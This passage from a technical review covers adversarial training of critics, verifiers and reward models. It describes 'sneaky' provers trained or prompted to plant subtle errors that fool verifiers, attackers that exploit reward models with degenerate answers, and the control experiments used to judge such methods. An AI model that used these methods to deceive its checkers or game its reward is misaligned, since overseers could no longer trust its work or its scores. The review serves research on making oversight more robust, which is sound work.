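Anil and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to freeze the verifier, based on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first and the prover responds as well as it can, then under the paper's assumptions the equilibria are exactly the reliable proof systems, in which some prover can establish every true claim and no prover can establish a false one. Training an attacker against a frozen critic imitates the game where the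 verifier commits first. However, Hammond and Adam-Day show that the correspondence fails when some of those assumptions are relaxed. Real attackers also don't respond perfectly, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier may accept false proofs that are hard to find.

### OpenAI's study of grade-school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models in a 2024 OpenAI study. They used models from the GPT-4 family, so their step counts are a poor guide to current systems, but the study is still the most detailed use of new attackers against critics of mathematical reasoning.

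One large model plays both provers. In the helpful role, it is meant to write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role, it is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and it is meant to convince the verifier anyway. The sneaky prover acts as an error injector, except that it writes the whole solution itself instead of altering a correct one. The provers and the verifier train on separate halves of a set of word problems, to which Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT.

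In every round, the verifier restarts from the same weights and receives the same amount of training on the same number of solutions per problem, so longer training can't explain any gain in robustness in later rounds. In round 0, all the solutions come from the untrained prover. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace some of these, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each source.

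The prover also restarts each round, so the sneaky prover is already a new attacker against a fixed verifier. In the main run, the sneaky prover took longer each round to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. However, it shares weights with the helpful prover, and learning two opposed roles at once could have slowed it down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role against the saved verifiers.

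### Three kinds of attack

They rewarded these attackers in three ways.

| Attack | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Relative convincingness | A solution that scores below the batch average gets a fixed penalty. Above the average, a wrong solution earns its margin and a correct one loses it. | At least 95% of solutions are wrong, and the wrong ones score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones |
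| Correctness-gated | A wrong solution earns the verifier's score. A correct one gets a fixed penalty. | Same as above |
| Score only ("goodharting") | Every solution earns the verifier's score, right or wrong. | Less than 20% of solutions are correct |

The first reward puts being convincing ahead of being wrong, and the second does the reverse. The third is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. An attacker trained with this reward isn't told to be wrong. Its accuracy collapses only if wrong solutions get high scores more easily than correct ones, and a developer faces the same risk when using a critic to train a solver.

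### Results by round and verifier size

All three attacks generally took more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues report size as a ratio between the verifier's and the prover's pretraining compute.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable and the prover wrote degenerate text |
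| 1/1,000 | The relative and score-only attacks still succeeded until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| 1 | The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds |

They suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all. A prover of the same size as the verifier may predict the verifier's mistakes more easily because the two are so similar. But they did not tune the training separately for each size, and accept that better settings might change both results.

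In a related experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover with the score-only reward in every round, then trained the next verifier on the resulting right and wrong solutions. The results also favoured medium-sized verifiers. Those between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size gained the most, and those at or below 1/1,000 of its size, or equal to it, gained less.

A critic doesn't have to be much smaller than its injector to improve. Chen and colleagues started both from the same seven-billion-parameter model, and the critic still got better at finding errors on human-labelled sets. Those sets are fixed, though, and a new attacker can still quickly find a way past a critic that has improved on them.

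Robustness to one attack only sometimes carried over to others. The verifiers from the main experiment, which trained against the relative reward, generally resisted all three attacks for longer. The verifiers from the score-only experiment became more robust to the other two attacks over the rounds in some cases but not in others. A developer who tests only with the attack used in training could therefore overestimate how much the verifier has improved against other attacks.

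### Style cues and a game that went backwards

When Kirchner and colleagues trained the provers with the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, so the verifier had apparently become easier to fool. The number of steps rose again only from round 5.

Their explanation is that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. A new sneaky prover that writes differently would fool it easily. A fresh attacker is a good test of this because it has no fixed style and can learn to imitate whatever the verifier accepts.

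The results from Kirchner and colleagues' small discriminator, which guessed which prover had written a solution, fit this explanation. It did little better than chance by the last round with the relative reward, but could tell the provers apart throughout with the correctness-gated reward. They also mention poor tuning and too few rounds as possible causes.

When such a weak model does no better than guessing, that rules out only simple cues, and a larger verifier might still notice subtler ones. A larger discriminator could look for these if it saw only wrong solutions from both provers, as *Precise Debugging Benchmark* showed its judges only code with bugs. Because the helpful prover's errors are accidental, this would also test whether the planted errors resemble natural ones.

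### How strong the evidence is

Kirchner and colleagues chose how much data to include from each earlier round by checking whether robustness rose across rounds for the verifier of size 1/1,000 with the relative reward. We would therefore expect some rise at that size from the selection alone, even if most mixtures would have produced none. They used the same mixture at the other sizes without tuning it again, so this selection affects the results for the verifier of size 1/100 less.

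However, those results cannot show continued progress. No attack on that verifier succeeded after round 0, so every later result is only "more than 8,000 steps". The round-4 verifier might be far more robust than the round-1 verifier or no better at all. The size that allows a comparison between later rounds is the one they used for tuning. (They also list 4,000 steps, not 8,000, for the same chart in their discussion of limitations. The smaller number may refer to the runs that produced the verifiers.)

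A failed attack can also reflect a bad attacker. Reinforcement learning depends on which solutions the attacker happens to try early on, so one attack per critic is weak evidence. In an invented example, five attackers with different random seeds train against each critic for up to 8,000 steps. Against the old critic, four succeed after 900, 1,400, 2,100 and 3,000 steps, and one fails. Against the new critic, two succeed after 1,800 and 5,200 steps, and three fail. The median rises from 2,100 to more than 8,000 steps, but a rank test on all ten runs gives a p-value of about 0.17. A developer who ran only one attacker against each critic might have seen 3,000 steps for the old critic and 1,800 for the new one, which would make the new critic look worse. Comparing averages would also mislead, because counting a failure as 8,000 steps would understate the robustness of the better critic.

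The criterion for the first two attacks also depends on the helpful prover. The attacker has to match the score of the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round, and the helpful prover is trained to raise that score. Suppose that score rises from an average of 1 to 2 over three rounds, while an attacker's wrong solutions start at 0 in every round and gain half a point per 1,000 steps. T then doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 steps, even though the verifier still scores wrong solutions the same way. The score-only attack doesn't have to match the helpful prover, and it also generally took longer in later rounds, so the helpful prover's rising score probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

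Another of their measures has the same weakness as an in-game win rate. They took n solutions, half of them correct, and recorded how often the verifier gave its highest score to a correct one. This rate rose over the rounds, but each verifier judged solutions from the helpful prover of its own round. The rate may have risen because those solutions became easier to judge, which is the purpose of the helpful prover's training. Having every verifier judge the same solutions would show whether the verifiers themselves improved.

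These results all come from one collection of fairly easy word problems with standard solutions and known answers. Kirchner and colleagues did not test the method on harder maths, code, or questions without a clear answer.

### Whether people can see the flaws

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that were easier for the verifier to check were also easier for people to check. In the main experiment, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. Excluding four who did no better than chance left about 16,000 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and far more of them were correct.

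The evidence about the sneaky prover is much weaker. The abstract reports that people became less accurate at judging its solutions over the course of training, but this comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain why they did worse on later rounds. Practice could have had the opposite effect and hidden part of the decline. In the same pilot, people's accuracy on solutions from the score-only experiment did not change significantly.

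GPT-4's validity ratings for small portions of the sneaky solutions offer some separate support. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating in each solution stayed low, so the flaws seem to have become more localized. In a round-3 example, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon covers 400. The solution's only error is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads the flatmates to buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

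But another solution from late in round 3, which counts the days from 1 November to 28 February, says November has 11 days and gets a total of 14 instead of 120. The verifier also gave this solution a high score. More training did not reliably produce subtle errors, and verifiers still accepted some errors that a person would notice at once.

### A replication with open models

In the OpenAI study, learning to write checkable solutions lowered the helpful prover's accuracy. It solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, changed the game to address this problem. They first train a solver for accuracy and then freeze it. A "faithful" translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that the verifier can check them, and a "sneaky" translator writes convincing solutions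 with wrong answers. The system's accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone.

The researchers used a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and translators with seven billion. Both restart in each round, and the verifier's data weights each new round twice as heavily as the one before. The researchers ran eight rounds but report how the attack progressed only for the first two. The sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1, which agrees with the earlier study but is a single comparison.

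Kim and Lee also reproduced the original game, with several changes to speed it up. In round 4, they stopped after the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's score in eight passes through the training data. This could mean the verifier had become robust, or that the helpful prover's score had become harder to match for another reason. The helpful prover ended up solving only 22.3% of the test problems, and if the ones it still solved were mostly easy, its correct solutions may have scored unusually high.

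One of Kim and Lee's examples shows how a planted error can come to resemble a natural one. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. Before training, the sneaky translator reached 168, added another 42, and included a claim that the verifier would be convinced. In round 8, it gave today's 126 books as the total, a mistake the untrained solver had made by accident. The faithful translator's round-8 solution also leaves out the final addition, so the two solutions differ mainly in the last number, and the verifier has to do the sum itself. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the new solutions easier to check.

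### Fresh attackers against reward models

Researchers have also trained attackers against reward models, which score answers to open-ended requests and guide chatbot training. A reward model's job is similar to a critic's, but there is usually no answer key to confirm that a high-scoring answer is bad.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) get around this by using a second reward model. Their attacker gets a higher reward when the target model scores an answer highly and the second model scores it badly. They add about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. Human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases against three leading reward models trained without this method.

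After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and further rounds brought little benefit. The plateau is unusually clear, but it may reflect the limits of the attack rather than a lack of remaining weaknesses in the reward model. The attacker can only find answers on which the two reward models disagree, so it misses any bad answer that both score highly.

Their results also show why stored attacks are a poor substitute for newly trained attackers. Answers that fooled one reward model seldom fooled another, so attacks collected against an old critic may reveal little about a new one. The improvement was also barely visible on RewardBench, a standard fixed set of paired answers, where the score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Yet a chatbot trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before it began to exploit the model's weaknesses.

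Training new attackers takes a lot of compute. One attacker took 192 GPU-hours to train, six times as many as the reward model it attacked. At that rate, a developer training five attackers against each of six checkpoints would need 5,760 GPU-hours. The developer could use less compute by training attackers against only the first and last checkpoints and scoring the others on stored flaws.

The successful attacks were also strange. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. People trying to write a good answer rarely do these things. A critic that learns to reject them becomes harder to exploit but not necessarily better at finding natural errors.

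*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on adversarial examples were harder to exploit, but the model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher error on ordinary validation data than the model with none. A model with a medium amount had a lower error on that data than the strongest, and chatbots trained with these two reward models did not differ significantly in quality. Developers should therefore measure ordinary detection alongside T.

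Ordinary training against a reward model can also serve as an attack, much like the score-only reward. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a chatbot against a reward model, retrained the reward model on the chatbot's new answers, and repeated this four times. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges. The reward models became harder to exploit over the rounds, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Keeping the data from all rounds worked best. The models were tiny by current standards, with 70 to 410 million parameters, but the researchers ran most settings with eight random seeds, so the results are less likely to be due to chance than those from a single run.

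### Attackers that only follow instructions

Prompting a capable model to deceive the critic takes far fewer resources than training one to do it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tests prompted deception on 198 difficult science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The prover knew the right answer and argued for a plausible wrong one over up to 12 exchanges. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of cases. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%. The difference is only about one standard error.

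These rates are a useful starting point, but they do not show how robust the verifier is. The prover got no reward for the arguments that worked, so it could not learn from them. On the attack curves above, the experiment measures only step 0. Two critics with the same miss rate at step 0 can still differ greatly in how long they withstand an attacker that trains against them.

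## Finding the cause of a gain or a plateau

A critic can improve on natural errors, in tournaments and against fresh attackers even if its opponent's improvement contributed nothing. Each round of self-play also gives the critic more training and more examples, and either could explain the gain. Developers can tell these explanations apart with control runs, which repeat the training with one factor removed.

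### Control runs

The most useful control freezes the injector, so that it still writes new flaws every round but never learns from the results. The critic gets as many updates as in self-play. If self-play produces a better critic than this control does, the injector's adaptation probably helped. Another control replaces the injector with random or rule-based changes, such as swapping two numbers, to show whether a learned injector is worth training. Developers can also leave out planted flaws and keep training the critic on the human-labelled data it started with.

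In the invented results below, every run starts from the same critic and uses the same number of updates. The scores are balanced accuracy on natural errors, averaged over several seeds.

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 70.0 | 74.5 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 8.0 |
| Frozen injector | 70.0 | 74.5 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 6.0 |
| Random flaws | 70.0 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 4.0 |
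| Human data only | 70.0 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 2.5 |

Self-play raised the score by 8 points, but training with a frozen injector raised it by 6, so the injector's adaptation accounts for only 2 points. Of the other 6, extra training on human data accounts for 2.5, random flaws add 1.5, and flaws from a learned injector add another 2. This split assumes that the factors don't interact, but sometimes they do. For example, the two anchors that Choi and colleagues tested helped far more together than separately.

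The top two rows match in round 1 because the injector has not changed yet. A developer who ran the control for only one round would wrongly conclude that adaptation is useless.

If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, the difference between one self-play run and one control run has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the 2-point difference could easily be chance. Five runs of each kind reduce the standard error to 0.95 points, and eight reduce it to 0.75. The control needs as many seeds as the main run because its variation adds just as much to the standard error.

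Restarting every critic from the same weights and training it for the same number of updates shows whether critics learn more from later flaws than from earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifiers this way. However, restarts can't show whether one critic would keep improving if its training continued.

### How a control can go wrong

A frozen injector should keep producing new flaws. If the control critic sees the same stored flaws every round, it may do worse from the repetition, which would exaggerate the value of adaptation. The two runs should otherwise use the same data. Choi and colleagues' frozen-injector run included reference bugs that their standard self-play run did not, so the runs differed in more than the injector's training.

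Freezing the injector is harder when one model plays both roles. Developers can stop rewarding the model for the flaws it plants, but those flaws will still change as it trains as a critic. In full self-play, practice at planting flaws might also teach the model to find them, so a comparison with the frozen run would measure the effect of training in both roles, which may be more than the effect of better flaws. The frozen run also uses less compute for the same number of critic updates, and the compute saved on the injector could go to more critic training.

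A gain can also come from greater consistency. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Chae, Alam and Rastogi studied *Absolute Zero* (2025), a method in which one model writes and solves its own tasks. The trained models did better than the original ones when they had only a few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the original models were slightly ahead, but the difference was not significant. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already find.

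Developers can look for the same effect in a critic by sampling the old critic, say, 16 times per item and taking the majority verdict. If these verdicts are as accurate as the new critic's single verdicts, majority voting could have given users the same improvement without training.

### What happens with a frozen generator

Much of the evidence on frozen generators comes from self-play in which a proposer writes problems and a solver learns to answer them. The proposer's role resembles the injector's, but solving a problem is a different skill from finding an error.

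Over a few rounds, freezing the proposer often lowers scores only slightly. *Spatial-Zero* (2026) trains a model to reason about space in images and gives every run the same number of solver updates. After three rounds, the full method was 1.16 points ahead of a run with a frozen proposer and 1.63 points ahead of a run that also froze the component that turns proposals into code. *Skill Self-Play* (2026), which trains a model to use software tools, reports a loss of 2.1 points from freezing the proposer and 3.2 points from also freezing the copy of the solver that judges difficulty. Differences this small are hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between training runs.

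Even papers that stress the need for co-evolution can report sizeable gains without it. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026), one run with a frozen proposer averages 33.7% over seven benchmarks, which the paper lists as a gain of 11.9 points. The paper still describes the gains with a frozen proposer as limited, and says that scores on some benchmarks fell.

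The harm from freezing can grow as training continues. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to write program specifications, then programs that a verifier could prove correct. After 99 updates, the model scored 38.6% with full self-play and 36.9% when only its work as a solver counted towards training. The solver-only run stopped improving by step 300 and was 14.4 points behind at step 499. Yang ran each version only once. The training problems included specifications from the test set, so the scores don't show how well the model would do on unfamiliar problems. Because one model played both roles, the 14.4-point gap may not come entirely from better specifications.

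### When adaptive problems did not beat fixed data

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, provide some of the strongest evidence from long runs. Over about 200 rounds, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model, the solver, to prove 3,323 target theorems in the proof checker Lean. A second model, the Conjecturer, wrote extra theorems for practice. When the Conjecturer didn't see the targets and was rewarded only for suitable difficulty, it wrote many theorems of useful difficulty, but the solver proved no more of the targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

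The results improved when the Conjecturer received an unsolved target and a third model, the Guide, scored its theorem for relevance and clarity. Bailey and colleagues estimate that this version would eventually reach a solve rate about 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. A frozen Conjecturer that received the targets gave results in between, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the Conjecturer produced. An injector rewarded only for fooling the critic could fail in a similar way.

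Their main score counts a theorem as solved once any attempt has succeeded, so it measures progress on the training problems but can't show whether the model has since forgotten how to prove some of them.

A student's project report for a Stanford course describes a more complete failure. The student trained a 0.5-billion-parameter solver on an arithmetic game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. A small network, the proposer, chose the difficulty of the problems and received the highest reward when the solver succeeded half the time. The solver's accuracy fell from 48.9% at step 25 to 40.5% at step 100, compared with 59.0% after training on a fixed, curated set and 49.4% with randomly chosen difficulties.

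The student traced this to the proposer collapsing onto a single hard setting. A larger reward for variety raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the same as with random difficulties. Also drawing half of each batch from the curated set raised it to about 58%, so the repaired method only matched the accuracy achieved with the fixed data. The test had just 50 problems and some runs stopped early, so the smaller differences mean little.

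Chae and colleagues also tried rewarding the proposer for problems that the solver gets right half the time. This lowered final validation accuracy by 2% compared with the original reward.

### Five causes of a plateau

If a critic's score stops rising, the explanation may lie in the test, the injector, the critic or chance.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The test set is saturated | Score the same checkpoints on harder items | Later critics do better on the harder items |
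| The injector no longer fools the critic | Check the in-game miss rate, or substitute a stronger injector | The miss rate is very low, or progress resumes |
| The injector has drifted | Score every checkpoint on natural errors | The critic still improves on the injector's flaws but not on natural errors |
| The critic lacks capacity | Train a larger critic on the same data | The larger critic keeps improving |
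| The difference is noise | Run a paired test and add seeds | The estimate is too uncertain to rule out a useful gain |

The harder items, the natural errors and the paired test are sensible places to start because they require only saved checkpoints. A gain or plateau may have more than one cause, so a positive result on one test doesn't rule out other causes.

**Saturation.** Any measure with a ceiling can produce a false plateau. The step limit may have done this for the OpenAI verifiers that no attacker fooled. A broad average can also hide a change. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and predict their output. When the training data included 40% of the programs that failed a validity check, accuracy on this task fell to 0.4%, but an average over several tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

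**The injector may no longer fool the critic.** SPC's failed second round is a possible example, since the critic was already winning most of its games. An injector can also stop producing anything new. In one of Pu and colleagues' runs with a strict validity check, the model learned quickly for 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, learned more slowly until step 440 while reusing old ones, and then stopped improving. Late in training with the strict check, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training pool. When Pu and colleagues relaxed the check after step 150 to admit 5% of the invalid programs, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict check.

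Developers should therefore track how many flaws enter training and how varied they are. *R-Diverse* (2026) warns that a proposer can return to the same kinds of problem in later rounds even if each batch looks varied. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that standard measures of word variety miss this stagnation. An injector that changes 7 × 12 = 84 to 74 and later changes 9 × 13 = 117 to 107 has made the same mistake with different numbers. Counting types of error across rounds would reveal the repetition.

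The critic can cause the shortage too. In one of Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the solver's answers became so uniform that it either always solved a given problem or always failed it. The Conjecturer received no reward in either case, so it couldn't learn. If a critic gives the same verdict every time, the same could happen to an injector whose reward depends on the critic sometimes missing an error.

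Without the Guide, Bailey and colleagues' Conjecturer began to write long theorems that joined many alternatives with "or". The share of such theorems rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver had more usable practice problems than with the Guide but proved fewer targets. Simple statistics, such as the length of the injector's edits, can give early warning of such drift, but only a test on natural errors can show whether it has harmed the critic.

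**Capacity.** A larger critic will often start with a higher score, so its gain in later rounds is more informative than the score itself. The stored flaws may also be too easy for it, because the injector produced them to challenge a smaller model. If the larger critic also plateaus, the data may be the problem.

Another way to check whether a model has reached its capacity is to train it on better labels. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, judge its own solutions to logic puzzles and then train on those judgements. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% over three rounds, which looks like a plateau. When the third round used the correct answers instead of the model's judgements, accuracy reached 52.6%, so the model still had the capacity to improve and was limited by its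 unreliable labels.

The gap was much smaller for a 12-billion-parameter model that revised its solutions using its own feedback, which reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when training used correct answers. Qi and colleagues did not use an injector, and planted errors usually come with more reliable labels than a model's assessments of its own work. The gap is therefore most relevant to schemes where a model must confirm that each planted error is real.

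The apparent gain in Qi and colleagues' third round may be noise. They tried four thresholds for accepting the model's judgements in each later round, and the scores above are the best of the four. Averaged over all four thresholds, accuracy was 42.2% in the second round and 42.4% in the third. Noise can also hide real progress. If a critic's score rises by 0.2 points with a standard error of 1 point, the true gain could be as large as 2 points, so it would be premature to call this a plateau.

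### Why an early plateau says little about later rounds

Two or three rounds provide too few scores to estimate where a critic will stop improving. Bailey and colleagues make such estimates for their solver with this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (M ÷ C)^B]

R(C) is the score after an amount of training C, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of training needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A, M and B are all unknown, so a study with three rounds has three new scores to fit three unknowns and none left to check the fit.

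Fitting this curve to the self-play row of the invented table, with the round number as C, gives a ceiling of 81.0%. The round-3 score could easily differ by 0.4 points by chance, which would put the ceiling at 78.5% if the score were lower or 91.5% if it were higher.

Bailey and colleagues' own estimate is steadier because they have far more data. Removing the last 30% of their main run lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. They excluded the first 100,000 proof attempts from the estimate because the rapid early gains did not represent the later trend. Those attempts cover about the first two to four rounds, since each round includes at least eight attempts per theorem. Some critic studies last no longer than that, but their rounds are not equivalent to these, so it is better to compare the number of updates and examples.

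Longer runs also show changes that no one could have predicted from an early score. Without the Guide, the surge of overcomplicated theorems began after about four million attempts, probably between rounds 75 and 150. One of Yang's runs, with different settings from the main one, rose to 51.3% by step 400 but fell to 12% by step 1,999.

Progress can also resume after a long pause, so a flat score can be misleading. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to evolve programs that play competitive games. The best program's score often stayed flat for long periods before jumping, and in one run it rose from 0.377 to 0.617 at iteration 200. Across runs, the jumps came between iterations 80 and 370. This method searches for better programs, so its timing may not carry over to critics.

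Some early plateaus last longer. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) ran six rounds of self-play with a four-billion-parameter model, whose average score on four general benchmarks levelled off after the third round. The paper argues that this kind of self-play is a form of imitation learning and therefore has an upper limit. If so, more rounds of the same training would add little, whereas a critic that plateaued only because its injector no longer produced challenging flaws could improve again with a new one.
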